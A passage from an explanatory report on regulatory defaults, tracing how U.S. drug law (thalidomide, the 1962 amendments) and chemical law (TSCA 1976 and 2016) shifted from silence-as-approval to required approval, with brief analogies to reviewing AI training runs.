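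Once a drug was on sale, the burden of proof shifted to officials, who could suspend it only if they found that new evidence showed it to be unsafe or that the application contained a false statement. Doubts that would have justified a refusal on day 59 were not enough to take the drug off the market on day 61. Congress also banned companies from mentioning in labels or advertisements that an application had taken effect, so they could not present a missed deadline as a government endorsement.

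### Thalidomide and the restarted clock

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative it had licensed from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal. Doctors abroad often prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it was on sale in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, one of the FDA's few full-time medical officers.

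Kelsey worked with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that the three worked in separate departments, one of them in another building, and Kelsey admitted they were "not much of a team". They found the application "incomplete in many respects". Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that the animal and human studies were unfinished, the company had not looked at long-term safety, and parts of the file were inconsistent. Kelsey declared the application incomplete rather than approving or refusing it, and the 60 days began again.

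The FDA historian John Swann explained in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times. Without the restarts, the Act's own extension to 180 days would have run out in March 1961, eight months before thalidomide left the German market. The Act's section on new drugs does not mention restarts, but a reviewer who could find something missing in each new submission could hold a drug back for as long as she liked, much as the agency in MIRI's September draft could by extending its deadline.

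Merrell's representatives complained to Kelsey's superiors, badgered her by telephone and called her complaints "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Meanwhile, doctors in Germany, Australia and other countries were reporting babies with severe birth defects. The drug was withdrawn in Germany in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its American application four months later.

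In 1960 Kelsey could not have shown that thalidomide caused birth defects, but under the 1938 Act she could block it because Merrell had not done the work to establish that it was safe. If the agency had been required to prove the drug unsafe, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale within months. Even so, Merrell could have started selling it if the agency had left a single submission unanswered for 60 days.

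The Act also did little to regulate drug experiments. It required the government to exempt drugs that qualified experts used only for research, and Merrell gave thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors under this exemption. A small number of American children were born with defects as a result.

### What the 1962 law changed

In October 1962, the U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which require a company to get approval before selling a new drug. Previously, a company could sell a drug if officials did not block its application. The law gives officials 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and they can take longer only if the company agrees. If they miss the deadline, the company still may not sell the drug.

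The law also raised the standard of proof. A maker must now supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works, defined in the law as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in people, by qualified experts. Officials must refuse an application without such evidence. But they must approve an application if none of the listed grounds for refusal applies, so they cannot turn down a drug merely because they would prefer to wait.

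| | 1938 rule | 1962 rule |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA does nothing | Sale may begin on day 60 | Sale may not begin |
| Time allowed | 60 days, or up to 180 after a written notice | 180 days, or longer if the company agrees |
| What the maker must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Ground for removing a drug later | New evidence that it is unsafe | New evidence that it is unsafe, or that leaves its safety or effectiveness unproven |

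Congress also had to decide what to do about drugs that had reached the market by default. A transitional rule treated applications already in effect as approved, but it did not permanently exempt them from the new standard. In a 1973 case, the U.S. Supreme Court described how the FDA had withdrawn the applications of a company selling products made with citrus bioflavonoids, after the company submitted no adequate studies of whether the products worked.

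### Peltzman's estimate of the lost drugs

The best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost comes from a 1973 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman in the *Journal of Political Economy*. By his count, companies introduced about 42 medicines a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A model fitted to the earlier years predicted that the rate would hardly have changed without the law, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to it. He found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs, and he compared its net cost to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

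Critics pointed out that new drug introductions had peaked in 1959 and were already falling when Congress acted. New drugs also became scarcer in countries the American law did not cover. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and concluded that regulation explained only part of the American decline. FDA officials objected that Peltzman's count weighted minor variants and breakthroughs equally, and argued that the number of important new drugs had held roughly steady. Thalidomide may also have made companies more cautious everywhere, regardless of the law.

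Peltzman's figures don't separate the effect of the new default from that of the effectiveness requirement, because Congress made both changes in the same law. Effectiveness trials take years, and companies would have to run them even if silence still counted as approval. The default adds only the time an application spends waiting for a decision, which a government can reduce with more staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, in return for targets on review times, and the median time to approve a new drug fell by nearly half over the next decade.

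### Thirty days for a trial

Under the U.S. Code, a company that wants to sell a drug must file full reports on its safety and effectiveness and wait for the FDA's approval. For tests of a new drug on people, the default is reversed. The company files its trial plan with the results of its laboratory and animal studies, and it may start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold".

A clinical hold differs from the holds that the United States and Britain placed on sales to Iraq because the FDA needs grounds for it, such as an unreasonable risk to participants or too little information to judge the risk. If the company asks in writing for the hold to be lifted, the FDA must also reply within 30 days and give its reasons, although it may still refuse. Because missing information can justify a hold, the company carries the burden of persuasion whenever the agency looks closely, as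 it did under the 1938 Act.

The 1962 law had already tightened the loose exemption that Merrell used. It let the government require animal test results before any human trial, signed promises from doctors to supervise the patients themselves, and records of what happened. Doctors also had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the doctors judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests.

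The two defaults fit the earlier inequality reasonably well. A first trial exposes a few dozen volunteers, so H, the possible harm, is limited. Doctors watch them closely and can stop the trial at once, so r, the chance of stopping in time, is high. Once a drug is on sale, thousands of doctors prescribe it to people nobody is monitoring. Thalidomide harmed children in many countries before doctors connected their birth defects to the drug. An AI training run is more like a trial if the developer can keep the unfinished model under control, and more like a sale if someone could steal the parameters.

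### Chemicals under the 1976 law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) set a default for new chemicals like the one that medicines had lost. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical, and it could start if the agency took no action in that time. The company had to submit the safety data it had, but it did not have to run any tests.

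The EPA therefore often had to argue that a chemical might be dangerous with almost no data about it. If a company objected to a proposed order, the agency had to ask a court for an injunction. The reviewer's job was easier under the 1938 drug law, which allowed it to refuse a drug because data was missing. Both laws treated silence as consent, but the drug law put the burden of persuasion on the company, while the chemicals law put it mostly on the agency.

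EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 of these notices since 1979. The agency negotiated 1,729 consent orders, which let a company make the chemical under conditions, and companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when the agency was about to act. Together these make up 9.5% of the total. For a further 1,557, the agency issued only a rule requiring notice of new uses. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports more broadly that the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80%, which could then go to market.

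Companies reported starting to manufacture only 14,206 new substances over the same period, about a third of the number they had notified. Many notices evidently covered chemicals that never became products. Delaying these chemicals would have done little harm, though neither the agency nor the company could be sure in advance which chemicals those would be.

### The 2016 amendment

Since 22 June 2016, when the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law, the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. The agency still has 90 days and can extend the period to 180, but a company can no longer start manufacturing just because that time has run out.

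The change took effect as soon as the president signed it, when several hundred chemicals were already under review. EPA (2016) reported three months later that the agency received about 1,000 submissions a year and wanted to keep decision times as close as possible to the old ones. The agency estimated that the law had raised its workload about fivefold. *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, a law firm's bulletin, reported that some 600 submissions were waiting by January 2017. The agency then cut the backlog to about 150, but only 10% of the chemicals it had reviewed since the change were subject to neither a consent order nor a rule on new uses.

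The agency's figures on outcomes show how differently the two systems treated the typical chemical.

| Outcome | Notices from 1979 to June 2016 (40,151) | Reviews completed from June 2016 to March 2025 (2,267) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | About 87% | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 4% by consent order, 4% by a rule on new uses only | 44% |
| Blocked, at least until the company supplies tests | Not counted separately | 1% |
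| Withdrawn | 5%, with EPA about to act | 21%, for any reason |

The first column counts notices filed and the second counts reviews finished, so they are not strictly comparable. But the difference in the top row is far too large for that to explain. Outright refusals are still rare. In March 2024, a federal appeals court threw out the orders covering nine of the 23 chemicals in the "blocked" row.

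The share of chemicals cleared without restrictions has also varied widely, from 16% in fiscal year 2017 to 66% in 2019 and 14% in 2023. The law did not change in those years, but the people applying it and their policies did. The agency can clear the use a company intends and issue a separate rule on other uses, so a chemical counted as unrestricted may still carry limits for everyone else. Finding that a chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk also takes a lot of judgment. Reversing the default guaranteed a decision but did not determine how strict it would be.

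### Late reviews

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the EPA finished fewer than 10% of its reviews from 2017 to 2022 within the 90 days. The EPA also has more time than that limit suggests. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that the 90 days begin only once EPA staff have checked the notice and judged it complete.

On 1 April 2025 the agency had 427 notices under review, and it had completed 216 in the previous fiscal year. At that rate a company at the back of the queue would wait about two years. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that works on chemical regulation, also put the average review at multiple years. The firm took some comfort from 18 notices that the EPA had received and decided within fiscal year 2025, which waited less than six months on average. But only quick reviews can start and finish within one fiscal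 year, so that average is a poor guide to how long the others take.

Understaffing explains some of the delay. In 2023 the EPA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the new chemicals division lacked the staff to finish reviews by the legal deadline, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The Inspector General also found that the division did not track changes to its records and used several separate record systems, which often went down.

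Companies cause some of the delay too. Between October 2024 and March 2025 the agency completed 258 risk assessments, and 80 of them were rework, often because a company had sent new information after filing. Of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to send more information or sign an order.

The agency loses little by being late. If it misses the deadline through its own fault, it must refund the company's fee, but it must still finish the review, and the company must still wait. Under the 1976 rule, the agency lost its easiest chance to restrict a chemical if it missed the deadline, so it had a strong reason to find the worrying cases quickly and ignore the rest.

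Mistakes in that sorting were hard to correct later. The GAO found that in the EPA's first ten reviews of chemicals already on the market, the agency met the deadline for the opening step but met only one of the later deadlines. In the earlier inequality, r is low for chemicals already in use, which is the main argument for checking them beforehand. But delaying a new chemical can harm health as well as cost businesses money, because factories keep using the old one in the meantime, and it may be worse.

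### Consent orders: allowed, on conditions

Since 2016, the EPA has restricted about 43 chemicals for every one it has blocked. Most of these restrictions are consent orders, which the agency negotiates with the company using standard language, according to EPA's *Boilerplate Language for Orders under Section 5 of TSCA*.

A template published by EPA (2024) gives the usual terms. The company must provide gloves or other protective equipment, and must either supply respirators or keep the chemical's concentration in workplace air below a set level. It must also submit toxicity tests before its total output passes a stated number of kilograms, so it can use early sales to pay for them. The agency's June 2024 standard order (EPA, 2024) contains sections on reporting cumulative volume and on limiting manufacture by other companies.

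*What Companies Should Know About TSCA Consent Orders*, another law firm's guide, lists three kinds of testing terms. The agency can recommend tests without requiring them, require them before output reaches a limit, or require them before production starts, and the company normally pays for the testing.

A recent order shows the weakest version. A company applied to make two forms of graphene oxide, a carbon material, as additives for composites and ingredients for nanomaterials. The EPA compared them with similar substances and worried about lung damage, but it had too little information to estimate the environmental risk. On 21 April 2026 it issued an order allowing production under certain conditions (National Law Review, *EPA Proposes SNUR for Graphene Oxide*, 2026). The order forbids any inhalation exposure to the first substance. It sets a secret annual production limit for the second,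 permits only one use, and requires workers who might breathe it in to wear respirators that cut exposure at least fiftyfold. The company may not release either substance into water.

The EPA identified lung and aquatic toxicity tests that would help it judge the two substances, but it did not require them. The restrictions stay until the agency changes or revokes the order. A company that finds them tolerable therefore has no reason to run the tests, and the EPA may never learn whether the substances are dangerous. In November 2026 the agency proposed a rule requiring other companies to give 90 days' notice before making or processing the substances without the same protections.

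### Why a condition can suit a reviewer better than a refusal

When the EPA finds that it has too little information about a chemical, it can either block the chemical until it receives test results or allow it under limits that should be safe even if the chemical turns out to be harmful. If the agency blocks the chemical, it gets no new evidence unless the company pays for tests on a product it cannot sell, and a small company may give up. Limits, such as a cap on volume, reduce the harm if the agency is wrong, and they are less likely to be challenged in court because the company has agreed to them.

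The change in default also changed how companies bargain with the EPA. Before 2016, a company that disliked the terms could refuse to sign and make the EPA justify an order. Since then, a company that refuses to sign has no permission to manufacture. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Improves Transparency for New Chemicals Review Program under TSCA* explains that the review ends and production can start once the company countersigns the order. In 2019, Bergeson & Campbell was surprised that 21 orders were waiting for a company's signature, since the two sides normally settle the terms beforehand. By April 2025, 81 cases were waiting. Some companies may have been holding out for better terms, or may have lost interest in the product.

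If a reviewer of training runs could not tell whether a developer's safety case was sound, it could use a cap on FLOP the way the EPA uses its limit on kilograms.

### Who checks that companies comply

Breaking a consent order is illegal, and the government can seek civil or criminal penalties or seize the chemical, but somebody first has to notice the violation. An order that EPA negotiated with DuPont, which took effect in 2009, shows how detection can fail. It covered chemicals in the GenX family, which the company used to make non-stick coatings. The order required DuPont to test the chemicals' toxicity, study how they move through the body, and capture or destroy nearly all of its emissions.

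In June 2017, newspapers in North Carolina reported that GenX had been found in the Cape Fear River downstream of the factory and in drinking water. The EPA had been reviewing the company's documents, but it did not inspect the factory for compliance with the order until after those reports. Chemours, which had taken over the business from DuPont, said the pollution came from a different process, in which GenX was an unintended by-product that the order did not cover.

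The Inspector General examined the case in 2020 and recommended that the agency's enforcement office review and approve the terms of consent orders before they became final. The staff who negotiated the terms were not responsible for enforcing them. The agency responded by creating a procedure for the enforcement office to comment on draft orders and by adopting new standard language, according to National Law Review's *EPA Develops New TSCA Section 5(e) Order Boilerplate* (2020).

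Environmental groups distrusted the new language. Denison (2020), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, complained that the EPA had "quietly" changed it and that a reporter had found the update buried on the agency's website. Campaigners also wrote to the EPA about the new model order, in a letter posted by Toxic-Free Future (2020). They argued that Congress had deliberately expanded the use of these orders in 2016, and listed worker protection, production limits and pollution controls among the things the orders can require. Because most orders use the same standard language, a small change in it can affect hundreds of chemicals without a separate decision on any of them.

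### How industry and environmental groups read the figures

The chemical industry sees the backlog as the main result of the 2016 law. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports that 416 of the 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026 were past the 90-day deadline, and 307 had waited more than a year. The council treats all of these as pending at the EPA. If the proportions were similar to those of April 2025, about a third were waiting for the company rather than the agency.

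The council also stresses that companies now file far fewer notices than before the amendment. The EPA received 589 notices of the main type in fiscal year 2015, 371 in 2018 and 178 in 2019. The American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023) records that the fee for a notice rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, at the start of fiscal year 2019. The new default may well explain much of the drop between 2015 and 2018, but the fee is the more obvious cause of the drop in 2019. Peltzman's critics raised a similar objection about the fall in new drugs, arguing that something besides the law had changed.

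Companies describe similar effects. Of the 19 manufacturers the GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays. Eleven said delays had hurt relations with customers, and six said they gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The GAO warned that its sample did not represent the industry, and it did not check every claim. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), an association of speciality chemical makers, 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of delays. Nearly half said reviews were slowing the development of substitutes for PFAS, the long-lasting pollutants that include GenX. SOCMA published the survey while lobbying Congress to change the law, so its percentages probably reflect the most frustrated companies.

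Environmental groups worry more about pressure to approve chemicals. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports that in 2023 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which represents government whistleblowers, claimed that EPA managers were altering risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market. The article also reports an industry claim that the agency had met its deadlines on only 28 of 399 chemicals. Both complaints can be true, since an agency with a long queue has a reason to look for shortcuts.

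The outcomes also support the environmental side. Before 2016, most chemicals passed with no formal finding, and reviewers have since restricted almost half of those they examined. Some of the earlier chemicals would surely have faced limits under the new rule. But reviewers often restrict a chemical because data are missing, which does not prove it is dangerous, so these figures are not a measure of how much harm the old default allowed.

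The new rule also gives opponents more to challenge in court, because an approval is a decision with stated reasons. There was little to challenge when the EPA merely dropped a notice. In August 2026 two campaign groups asked a federal appeals court to review the approvals of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Other groups are challenging the EPA's revised review procedures of December 2024 in the same court. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), those procedures might reduce delays.

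The queue's length has hardly changed. The EPA reported 564 submissions waiting in April 2025, and Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 on 1 June 2026, including small-volume exemptions. The agency had made only 13 findings of "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" so far in 2026, so the high clearance rate of 2019 has not returned.

Both chambers of Congress held hearings early in the year on drafts that would have amended the law and renewed the EPA's power to charge fees, which was due to expire on 30 September. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). With elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments and extended the fees only until 11 December, National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s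 TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports. Companies still need the EPA's decision before they can manufacture, but the fees that help pay for its reviewers are not guaranteed after 11 December.
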